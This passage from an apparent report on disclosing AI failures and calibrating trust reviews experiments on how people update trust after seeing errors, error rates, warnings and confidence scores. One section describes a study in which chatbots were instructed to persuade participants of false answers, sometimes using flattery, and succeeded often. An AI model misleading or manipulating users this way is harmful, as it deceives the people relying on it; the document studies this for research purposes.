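Now suppose the hospital publishes only the 10 errors, and both patients take them for the whole record. With c at 0 and f at 10, the believer's trust falls to 47.5% (9.5 ÷ 20) and the sceptic's to 30% (6 ÷ 20). The believer's trust goes from 5 points too high to 42.5 points too low, and the sceptic's from 30 points too low to 60 points too low.

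What the patients lack is the denominator, the total number of scans from which the errors came. The same 10 errors should lead to very different estimates depending on that total:

| Scans behind the 10 errors | Program's actual accuracy | Believer's new estimate | Sceptic's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Total not given, list read as the whole record | Could be any of these | 47.5% | 30% |

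If a disclosure says that the errors occurred among 10,000 scans, even someone who already believed in the program should trust it more than before. Without the total, patients reach the same estimate whether the program is wrong half the time or once in a thousand, so the disclosure lowers their trust without calibrating it.

Publishing only successes causes the opposite problem by raising trust too high. If the patients saw the 90 correct scans and took them for the whole record, the believer's estimate of reliability would rise to 99.5% and the sceptic's to 96%.

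A percentage on its own also leaves out how many cases were tested. "Right 90% of the time" could summarise 10 scans or 10,000, and the smaller test deserves much less weight. After 9 successes and 1 failure, the sceptic should raise their estimate only to 75%.

### Reading a list of failures carefully

A careful reader can avoid mistaking a list of failures for the whole record by asking how likely the list would be if the program were good, and how likely if it were bad. The list is evidence about the program's quality only to the extent that those two probabilities differ.

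Over many scans, a reliable program is almost as likely as an unreliable one to make at least one mistake. In 100 scans, a program that is right 95% of the time has a 99.4% chance of making an error, and one that is right 60% of the time is practically certain to make one. Anyone who already knew that the program sometimes fails should therefore hardly change their estimate of its reliability when they hear only that it has made a mistake.

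The number of errors can be informative if the reader knows how the list was compiled. If the hospital lists every error, and she knows that the program read 100 scans, a list of 10 errors means that it read the other 90 correctly. The sceptic, who would have expected 40 errors, should then trust the program more, and the believer, who would have expected 5, should trust it slightly less. But if the hospital always publishes the 10 most instructive errors, the list will have 10 entries whether the program made 10 errors or 1,000, so its length gives neither of them a reason to revise their estimate.

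Most real lists probably fall between those extremes, because staff overlook some errors even when no one deliberately leaves any out. If the reader thinks the list includes half of all errors, she should treat 10 entries as roughly 20 errors.

The kinds of error on the list may matter more than the number. Suppose 8 of the 10 errors were on children's scans, but only a fifth of all scans were of children. If errors were equally likely on every scan, at least 8 of the 10 would be on children's scans less than once in 10,000 times. The program seems to fail 16 times as often on a child's scan as on an adult's, since (8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.8) = 16. The reader can work this out without knowing the total number of scans, as long as errors on children's scans were no more likely to be listed than errors on adults' scans. She still doesn't know how often the program is wrong, but she knows to be more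 careful with its results for children.

If she also has the totals, she can apply the updating rule to each group. Of the 100 scans, 20 were of children, with 8 errors, and 80 were of adults, with 2 errors. A believer who began at 95% with an S of 10 for both groups would end at about 97% for adults and 72% for children. The disclosure would rightly raise her trust in the results for adults and lower it for children. An average trust score would not show most of that improvement.

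Sometimes a single failure reveals its cause. If a slow network once made the program attach the previous patient's result to a new scan, staff would know to check patients' names whenever the network was slow. The updating rule doesn't capture this because it counts the mix-up as just one more error.

### The conditions

Before a disclosure can improve people's decisions as well as their beliefs, five things have to be true:

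- The record is representative of the cases people will meet.
- People notice it.
- They believe it.
- They attach it to the right system and task.
- They act on it.

A complete record of successes and failures can still be unrepresentative. It may come from a hospital with different patients, or from a version of the program that the vendor has since replaced. Ding and colleagues point out that a system's trustworthiness and people's perceptions of it both change during use, so calibration needs continuous monitoring.

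If people don't notice the record, c and f are both zero for them and their estimates don't change. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* said they never noticed the "SOL" warning. Placement and timing therefore matter as much as content, and the FDA suggests showing on-screen warnings at high-risk steps in the work.

Patients who doubt the published record give it less weight. If both patients count each published case a tenth as much as one they had seen themselves, 90 successes and 10 failures count as 9 and 1. The believer then moves to 92.5% and the sceptic to 75%, so both still move in the right direction. But even a complete and honest record can mislead them if they discount only the successes, perhaps because they think a hospital would exaggerate its successes but would hardly invent failures. The record then counts as 9 successes and 10 failures, and the believer falls to 64% and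 the sceptic to 52%.

People may also let evidence of one system's failures lower their trust in other, reliable systems. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four drones with target-recognition software and could check the images before accepting its decisions. In one version, three drones were always right and the fourth was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew these figures performed better than those who didn't, and they checked the faulty drone most. But they also checked the three perfect drones more often than participants who had learned that all four were perfect. Disclosing one drone's errors therefore also caused some unnecessary doubt about the others.

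People can believe the record without acting on it. Biswas and colleagues distinguish three cases, in which people's beliefs don't change, change too little, or change without changing their reliance. The remedies differ. A clearer summary of the evidence might help someone whose beliefs haven't changed, while a doctor who believes the figures but has no time to check scans needs more staff.

### When disclosure does something else

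Disclosure might calibrate trust, but it might also simply lower it, leave it unchanged, or raise it because people admire the candour. Researchers could test for calibration by taking two groups with the same initial estimate and showing one a record of 90 successes in 100 scans and the other a record of 60 successes in 100, presented in the same way. Under the updating rule with an S of 10, the groups should end up about 27 points apart. In the other three cases, their trust should remain about equal, whether it falls, stays the same or rises.

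If trust falls in both groups alike, the most likely explanations are that the record is unrepresentative because it leaves out the program's successes, or that people don't believe the successes it includes. A fall after a single disclosure doesn't prove either explanation, since all the readers may have trusted the program too much. Trust in other programs may also fall, in which case people have applied the evidence to the wrong systems.

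Some evidence that seems to support the pessimistic prediction is about disclosing the use of AI rather than its failures. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites work by Schilke and Reimann, who found across 13 experiments that people lost trust in someone who disclosed using AI. Those people were judging the person, and the disclosure gave them no information about successes or failures. The same review cites advertising research in which disclosing AI use had both positive and negative effects. None of this shows how people would respond to a program's record.

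Disclosure may change nothing because people didn't notice the record, believe it or act on it, or because nothing ought to change. A patient who already thought the AI was right 90% of the time has no reason to revise that estimate after reading that it succeeded on 90 of 100 scans. A doctor may lower her estimate from 95% to 90% without changing what she does. If an error costs $1,000 and a $20 check catches every error, she should check every scan at either estimate.

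If the hospital's candour alone raises people's trust in the program's accuracy, they are mistaking evidence about the hospital for evidence about the program. The exception is a sceptic who had doubted the hospital's figures. If the hospital's openness about the 10 failures persuades her to believe the 90 successes, her estimate of the program's accuracy should rise, and it will be closer to the truth.

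## What people learn from seeing an AI system fail

The case for disclosing failures depends on people revising their trust sensibly when they meet new evidence. For decades, psychologists have tested whether people do this by having them use a machine and watch it fail. These experiments avoid one obstacle that a published record faces, because participants see the failure themselves and don't have to trust a hospital's account of it.

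### Camouflaged soldiers

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a series of experiments in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base. Each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. The students decided whether a soldier was there, and only then saw the result from a "contrast detector", a program that supposedly scanned the picture for signs of a person.

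After the last slide, some students learned how many errors they and the program had made. Every student then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons from their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents for each correct answer on ten slides picked at random. Even among students who had learned that the program made far fewer errors than they did, 81% chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, 23% explained that they trusted the program less than their own eyes.

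The result reversed in another study, where students saw the program's verdict, "present" or "absent", before they answered. They knew that the program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Their error score was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they were more likely to err by following bad advice than by ignoring good advice. This held at all three levels of accuracy. Students in this study judged each slide, whereas those in the first study made a single choice about the whole program. Still, a designer who had seen only one of the studies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether people trust such programs too much or too little.

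*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three more studies of the soldier-spotting task, using students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students initially considered the program trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions unless they had an explanation of why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the program and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

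That last finding is a problem for anyone who hopes that explaining failures will calibrate trust. If students had learned, say, that the program could mistake a shadow for a crouching man, they could have checked the shadowy slides more carefully and accepted the rest. But an explanation that raises trust in good and bad programs alike doesn't help people tell them apart, and perhaps only makes the errors seem excusable. An explained limitation probably needs an error rate beside it, so that readers know how often to expect the error.

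### Algorithm aversion and its limits

Researchers now call this kind of reaction algorithm aversion, a term they associate with a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. According to *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), that paper found that people who have seen an algorithm's imperfections may rely on it less afterwards.

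Relying less on a system after it errs is often reasonable, but it is a mistake when the alternative is worse, as it was for the students who gave up coupons by betting on themselves. Similarly, in a 1999 experiment cited in the 2001 report by Dzindolet and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

In other experiments, failures hardly changed how much people relied on automation. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. People could run each of its three subsystems manually or automatically, and one subsystem failed from time to time. According to the 2001 report, people rarely switched a subsystem between automatic and manual control during a session, even after a failure. Some preferred automation and others preferred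 to do the work themselves. An earlier theory had predicted that trust would collapse after each failure and slowly recover.

People also penalise human advisers for mistakes. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions overlooked an invalid course. Either the adviser or an AI assistant always caught the mistake in time, and every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Trust in the adviser still fell, and the AI assistant gained no trust for catching the error. The experiment didn't compare the penalties for human and machine mistakes, so it can't show whether people treat algorithms more harshly. It does suggest that people can see an AI system do something useful without trusting it more.

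People also show the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which they trust computers more than they should. The two findings can both be true if people start with high expectations of a machine and lose them when they see it fail. Whether they lose them seems to depend on how clearly they can see the failure.

### Learning with and without the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot, which can argue for its answers, unlike a program that only shows "present" or "absent". Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard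 enough that participants in the first two experiments got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

The participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

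These are the percentages of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, according to how often it had been right in the first four:

| Experiment and fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Right 4 times | Right twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
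| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant confident, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: participant confident, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment, with 420 students, gave participants the best chance of resisting the assistant, because the fifth question was the one each student had answered most confidently and correctly. The assistant was therefore wrong on that question in every conversation, whatever its record. Students who had seen the answers gave up a correct belief 67% of the time if the assistant had been right until then, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Among students who had not seen the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that being wrong four times in a row made the assistant less persuasive to these students.

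The 67% of students who swapped a right answer for a wrong one made a sensible choice on the evidence they had. They had just learned that, despite feeling confident, they were wrong on two of the first four questions, while the assistant was wrong on none. Calling this overreliance because the final answers were wrong is the mistake of judging in hindsight that Guo and colleagues warn against. But if it is sensible to trust an assistant with a good record, that record can also be used against people. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times then talked participants into a false answer 96% of the time.

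The 61% in the first experiment is harder to excuse, because these participants had watched the assistant fail four times out of four, and many still followed it on a question they were unsure about. The updating rule can explain some of this. With a starting estimate of 80% and an S of 10, a person's estimate would still be 57% after four failures (8 ÷ 14). But an assistant that is right 80% of the time would fail four times in a row only once in 625 attempts, so a participant who thought about that should have suspected something worse than bad luck. When there are only two choices, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can pick the other answer.

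After the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one, so in a sense they did know it was less reliable. This is another example of the gap between trust and reliance, which a survey alone would have missed.

### Why four wrong answers taught so little

Without the answers, participants had to judge the assistant by its arguments, and they had some ability to do so. During the first four questions of the third experiment's conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the assistant came to accept its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage over false ones of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their own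 view, but only about 1 point when they were 50% confident. People mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know, so they will usually be in the less confident position.

Participants who resisted a false argument didn't go on to doubt the assistant that had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. That caution had some basis, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

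The design also removed a clue that people often have, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. A person who knows a subject well can learn a lot from this. The assistant agreed with each participant's first answer in exactly two of the first four conversations, whether it was always right or always wrong, so participants could not judge its accuracy by counting agreements. Earlier research found that people could judge human advisers without feedback when the advice was a number. For example, anyone who knows roughly when the US Constitution was written can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable. Two-choice questions have no such absurd answers, and a fluent explanation may make a bad answer look reasonable.

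The odds of persuading participants were also about two and a half times as high when the assistant flattered them in its first message, but flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have caused the difference. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

Feedback didn't teach participants why the assistant was wrong. Those who had seen it fail every time rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The researchers had in fact told it to mislead participants. The difference affects what a person should do next, because an honest mistake may affect only one subject, while an assistant working against its user could mislead that person about anything.

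The experiments have limits. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations with the assistant. An assistant instructed to defend a wrong answer may also be more persuasive than one that has made an ordinary error and would admit it when challenged.

### AI advisers and human ones

In the fourth experiment, all the participants saw the correct answers, and some of them talked to another participant instead of GPT-5. Like GPT-5, the human advisers were told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The gap was already there in the first conversation, when the AI persuaded participants it disagreed with 83% of the time and the human did so 50% of the time.

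A good record made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, people adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right twice. For humans the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that the human advisers explained things badly even when they were right. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". These advisers were members of the public arguing about physics puzzles, so the result doesn't show that people prefer AI to a doctor or a lawyer.

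The same data show something close to algorithm aversion. Among participants whose adviser was right only half the time, those with an AI adviser sided with it in 74% of disagreements in the first conversation and 55% in the fifth. For human advisers, the rate fell from 50% to 45%. Errors therefore reduced agreement with the AI more than agreement with humans, but the AI's final rate was still no lower than that of a human adviser who had never been wrong. Whether this counts as aversion depends on whether one measures the fall in agreement or its final level.

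Trust also did not grow much with good experience. Agreement with the AI that was always right rose only from 83% to 90%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in chatbots and then lose it. If that is generally true, users mainly have to learn about failures, since successes mostly confirm what they already believed.

### Reported beliefs that don't move

People may fail to learn even when they see the right answer every time. Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task per person and 7,200 trials in all. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, and found out whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The estimate didn't change after 67.3% of the trials.

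Some of those unchanged reports make sense, since an expected outcome gives a person little reason to revise. Biswas and colleagues found that a report was more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising. But surprise can't be the whole explanation. Some participants never changed their estimate within any of the three tasks, even though the outcomes they saw were as surprising on average as everyone else's. Their estimates began and ended about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. Participants who did change their estimates also began about 30 points off, but ended about 21 points off.

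Biswas and colleagues found that people revised about half as far as the updating rule prescribes. The slope was 0.494, where 1 would mean full agreement with the rule and 0 would mean no response. Among only the reports that had changed, the slope was 0.949.

The second figure can't show that people learn almost perfectly when they do learn, because it leaves out the trials on which they didn't change their answers. Suppose a man starts at 80 and, on each of four trials, sees evidence that should lower his estimate by 5 points. He learns half as much as he should, so his private estimate falls to 77.5, 75, 72.5 and 70. But he answers only in multiples of five, and changes his answer only when his private estimate reaches the next one, so he reports 80, 75, 75 and 70. Two of his four reports changed, each by the correct 5 points. Measured on those two trials alone, his slope would be a perfect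 1, although he moved 10 points in total when he should have moved 20.

The same numbers could come from a group in which some people ignore the evidence and the rest follow it exactly, or from people who are tired of moving a slider. Biswas and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. But if people round their answers, the survey understates how much they learned.

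### Why some errors weigh more

Two systems with identical records can leave people with quite different levels of trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI system classifying 14 images. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Some saw no errors, while the others saw one, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. The error was either serious or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point.

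Trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 in the groups assigned to minor errors and 3.03 in those assigned to serious ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Reacting to severity is partly reasonable. A serious error shows that relying on the system can do more harm than one had thought, so its output deserves more checks even if its accuracy is unchanged. Reacting to timing is harder to justify. A failure on the last image could mean that the classifier is getting worse, but one error in 14 is weak evidence of that. More likely, participants reacted to it because it was freshest in their memory when they rated their trust. A company could exploit this by ending a demonstration with easy cases, a risk that Freel and colleagues also raise.

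The effect may not be general. Freel and colleagues found clear differences between conditions only in the military role, and they describe people as more forgiving in the social-media role. But the role had no significant effect in their overall analysis, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two groups reacted differently. When they excluded people who saw no error, the combined effect of timing and severity weakened and could have been due to chance. They also cite research on robots in which serious errors did more damage at the beginning than at the end.

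Errors reduce people's trust more when the system is confident in them. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people judge a simulated question-answering system that showed a confidence score with each answer. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look them up. Participants said whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether the system was correct. In the control group, the system was wrong about 30% of the time, but its confidence was usually low when it was wrong. These participants bet more over time, despite seeing many errors. A second group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a high confidence score. Their bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group.

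Participants who instead saw five correct answers with low confidence scores also bet less, though the drop was smaller. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the high-confidence answers were wrong and the low-confidence ones were right. The control group is better evidence that people can tolerate errors when they have some warning about which answers to doubt.

The kind of failure should matter as well. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) distinguishes two kinds in automated driving. A limitation is when the car meets a road it wasn't designed for and hands control back to the driver. A malfunction is a sudden error on a road the car should be able to handle. A driver who has met a limitation knows where to expect the next one and can go on trusting the car on the roads it was designed for, whereas after a malfunction she has reason to trust it a little less everywhere.

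People can detect errors for themselves on tasks that look easy. A user who sees an AI system date the Constitution to the wrong century needs no feedback to know the answer is wrong, and she may infer that the system will also fail at harder tasks. That inference works fairly well for a human adviser, but it is riskier for an AI system, which may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. If users judge a system mainly by the errors they can see, they will undertrust one that does badly on simple questions and well on difficult ones, and overtrust one that makes only mistakes they can't detect.

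### How slowly trust recovers

After its five confident errors, Dhuliawala and colleagues' system returned to normal for 45 questions, but bets barely recovered. Over the last 20 questions, participants who had seen the errors bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in the control group. In a separate comparison, one confident error caused no clear drop in the average bet, three lowered it by 0.8 cents, and five lowered it by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine errors lowered bets no more than five did, but they reduced participants' winnings more.

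Slow recovery of trust can be reasonable. If a system is right 95% of the time, it takes 19 successes to balance one failure, so someone whose trust recovers after three has regained it too quickly. In the betting game, a system that was right on 70% of ordinary questions and wrong on five extra ones would have been right on about 64% of all 60 questions. Participants who remembered everything should therefore have ended up slightly more cautious than the control group, but it is doubtful that they should have bet a fifth less.

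Participants' judgement recovered more than their bets did. Over the last 20 questions, they correctly judged whether the system was right 90% of the time, close to the control group's 92%. They could again tell good answers from bad, which Lee and See call resolution, but their general level of confidence in these judgements stayed low. A researcher who measured only the bets would miss what participants had learned from 45 further questions.

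Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people bet less on both, though the drop was larger for the subject with the errors. So participants noticed where the system had failed, but their distrust spread too far if the system was still as reliable in the other subject.

Early mistakes may be easier to forgive. Some participants in Freel and colleagues' study said they had a poor opinion of the system after it got the first image wrong, but thought better of it as correct answers accumulated. Participants in the military role who had seen a serious error were less willing to revise their opinion. One said the system's later success "doesn't mean anything" because it had already shown what it was capable of.

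### What a user can learn at work

A programmer finds out within seconds if AI-written code won't run. Someone who takes an AI system's advice on a diet or a career may wait years for a result, and then can't tell how much of it was due to the advice. Direct experience can calibrate trust when users soon find out whether the system was right, its errors are common enough for them to encounter, and it stays the same long enough for them to learn how reliable it is. It will do little to calibrate trust in advice that nobody checks, even for someone who uses the system every day.

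Many jobs fall between these cases, because the user learns the truth about some outputs and not others. A doctor who uses the hospital's scan program soon learns whether each alarm was right, because a radiologist checks it. Only about half of the alarms are genuine, so she would badly underrate the program if she judged it by the cases whose outcome she knew. If she judged alarms and all-clears separately, she would learn how far to trust an alarm but nothing about the all-clears.

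Missed bleeds may come to light days later, in another department, or never. Even if the doctor heard about every one, there would be too few for her to learn much from them. A patient, who may have one such scan in a lifetime, can learn almost nothing from experience.

To learn whether the all-clears were correct, the doctor needs someone to follow up the patients and tell her what happened. Feedback had an effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that these results could change how she uses the program. But many of Biswas and colleagues' participants received every answer and did not change their estimates, so the hospital might do better to give her the running total than to send her the results one at a time.

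## What people do with stated error rates, warnings and confidence scores

A running total of an AI system's results gives its error rate, which is the most general disclosure of its failures. Experiments suggest that general disclosures sometimes change how much people trust a system but rarely help them tell its good answers from its bad ones. More specific disclosures, such as explained limitations and confidence scores, can help people tell them apart, though several have backfired.

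### Overall error rates

A published record can restore trust that a machine deserves. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which Bliss and others examined the "cry wolf" effect, where people ignore an alarm because earlier ones were false. Publicising the alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect. But a good record doesn't always persuade people. In the 1999 experiment by Moes and others, two-thirds of the students ignored an aid that had outperformed them.

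Dzindolet and colleagues point out that an aid's reliability means little without a standard of comparison. A doctor who reads that the hospital's scan program is wrong on 9.5% of scans can't tell whether to defer to it unless she knows how often she would be wrong herself. But knowing both figures isn't always enough, as it wasn't for the students in 1999. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that reliability figures might have more effect if people saw them throughout a task instead of only near the start.

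People also weigh a model's stated accuracy against the accuracy they observe. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments in which lay people made predictions with a model's help. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy participants observed in use. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants changed a prediction to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with what participants observed. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence scores together. Summarising this research, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, write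 that observed accuracy often outweighs the other two.

Whether a user should trust her own experience over a stated error rate depends on how surprising that experience would be if the rate were correct. Suppose a model's makers state that it is right 95% of the time, and a user sees it get 17 of 20 answers right. A model that accurate would do this badly in about one in 13 sets of 20 answers, so she has only a weak reason to doubt the figure. If she sees it get 11 of 20 right, the chance of a result that bad is less than one in a million, and she can conclude that the figure doesn't apply to her cases.

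Some people may not understand accuracy stated as a percentage. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tried explaining it with familiar analogies. The analogies made accuracy easier to understand, but this didn't necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or the team's performance. That may be because an average doesn't show which answers to reject.

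A high stated accuracy might even do harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues, without an experiment, that users assume a good average applies to each answer and stop checking. This can happen, but whether it matters depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how much users checked before. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a user checks a random half of its answers. If a check exposes every error, she misses 5 errors per 100 answers. If the chatbot improves to 94% and she stops checking, she misses 6. If it improves to 99%, she misses only 1, and she was right to stop.

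A language model's accuracy when tested alone can differ greatly from the accuracy of a person who uses it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bean and others gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own. People using one of the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Newer models may narrow that gap, but a hospital that published the 94.9% for its patients' chatbot would be disclosing a true figure that badly overstated how well patients would do with it.

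### General warnings

A general warning that an AI system can make mistakes is easier to provide than an error rate, since nobody has to measure anything. Blanchard and colleagues find that such warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed results. They cite a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some students saw the standard warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and others saw none. The warning made no clear difference to how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice.

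The students may have been behaving sensibly if they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The warning is also the same whether the answer above it is right or wrong, so it could only have changed their behaviour by making them more cautious about every answer.

Even a warning that lowers trust may not protect people from particular errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and others (2025), who discredited AI as a source of information before showing people AI-written misinformation. Participants became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims had about as much influence on their reasoning as before.

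Blanchard and colleagues explain such results by separating three steps that researchers often treat as one. A user has to suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it, and then act on what she finds. A warning is meant to prompt suspicion, but it doesn't give her a source to consult or the time to consult one, and suspicion doesn't help if she checks the answer and misses the error. Most of the studies in their review measured only people's final decisions, so it is often unclear which step failed.

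Companies may have other reasons to post warnings, such as limiting their liability, though Blanchard and colleagues doubt that this works very well. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues also note that organisations that post warnings usually advertise the same system as reliable, which may cancel any doubt the warnings create.

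### An explained limitation

A warning can be more informative if it includes a reason for the failures. Ventura and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 418 adults matched to the British population by sex, age and region. Each participant judged 15 predictions by an AI system that checks photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each photograph came with a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a reliability score that was lower when the photograph was unlike the model's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

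These signals sometimes conflicted. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the map closely matched an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was only 11. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

Before starting, participants saw one of five introductions. The first had no example predictions, the second had two in which the AI was confident, the third had two in which it was unconfident, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

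Only the introduction that included the limitation clearly changed people's ratings of individual cases, and it raised them. Participants who had read about the limitation rated their trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who had seen no examples. They also estimated accuracy to be about 6 points higher. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

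The limitation may not have caused even this 6-point gap. People who read about it had also seen two examples, which the no-example group had not. The fairest comparison is with the fourth introduction, which was identical except that it left out the limitation. Trust was only about 2 points higher with the limitation than without it, a difference that could easily be chance, so the 6-point gap may come from having more information of any sort. Explaining failures could still plausibly reassure people, since Dzindolet and colleagues' students also trusted a program more after learning why it might err.

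The limitation was also hard to use because it gave participants a reason to worry about photographs in general, but little help in deciding which of the 15 predictions to doubt. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had more success with descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, those descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately on three kinds of task. Users can recognise the cases such a description covers, as in the earlier example of the X-ray program that does badly on children.

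### Six benchmarks for one rating

Ventura and colleagues also tested whether the introductions brought people's trust closer to what the AI deserved. They compared the ratings with six benchmarks, including the AI's accuracy on the whole test set and several measures of its performance on the 15 cases each person saw. Whether a rating looks well calibrated can depend on which benchmark is used.

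Suppose 5 of the 15 lesions are melanomas and the AI flags 4 of them. It also flags 3 of the 10 harmless ones. Suppose too that its accuracy across the whole test set is 90%. A participant who gives it an average rating of 73 would compare with five possible benchmarks like this:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Value | A rating of 73 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 15 cases | Share of all predictions that are right (11 of 15) | 73% | Calibrated |
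| Precision | Share of flagged lesions that are melanomas (4 of 7) | 57% | 16 points too high |
| Recall | Share of melanomas that the AI flags (4 of 5) | 80% | 7 points too low |
| F1 score | A combination of precision and recall | 67% | 6 points too high |
| Accuracy on the whole test set | Share of all test predictions that are right | 90% | 17 points too low |

Which of these is the right benchmark depends on the purpose. A patient whose lesion the AI has flagged should care about precision, while a health service worried about missed cancers should care about recall. In the experiment, case ratings came closest to the AI's accuracy on the cases people had seen, whichever introduction they had read. Scores on the general questionnaire mostly came closest to recall. Ventura and colleagues warn that both matches may be coincidence.

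In one study, the set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 30% of the variation in how well calibrated their case ratings were, while the introduction to the system explained only about 3%. The paper concludes that experience with a system matters more than what people learn about it in advance. But part of that difference comes from its measure of calibration. If everyone rated every case 70, people who saw cases with 70% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, and people who saw cases with 50% accuracy would be off by 20 points. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration without having affected anyone's trust.

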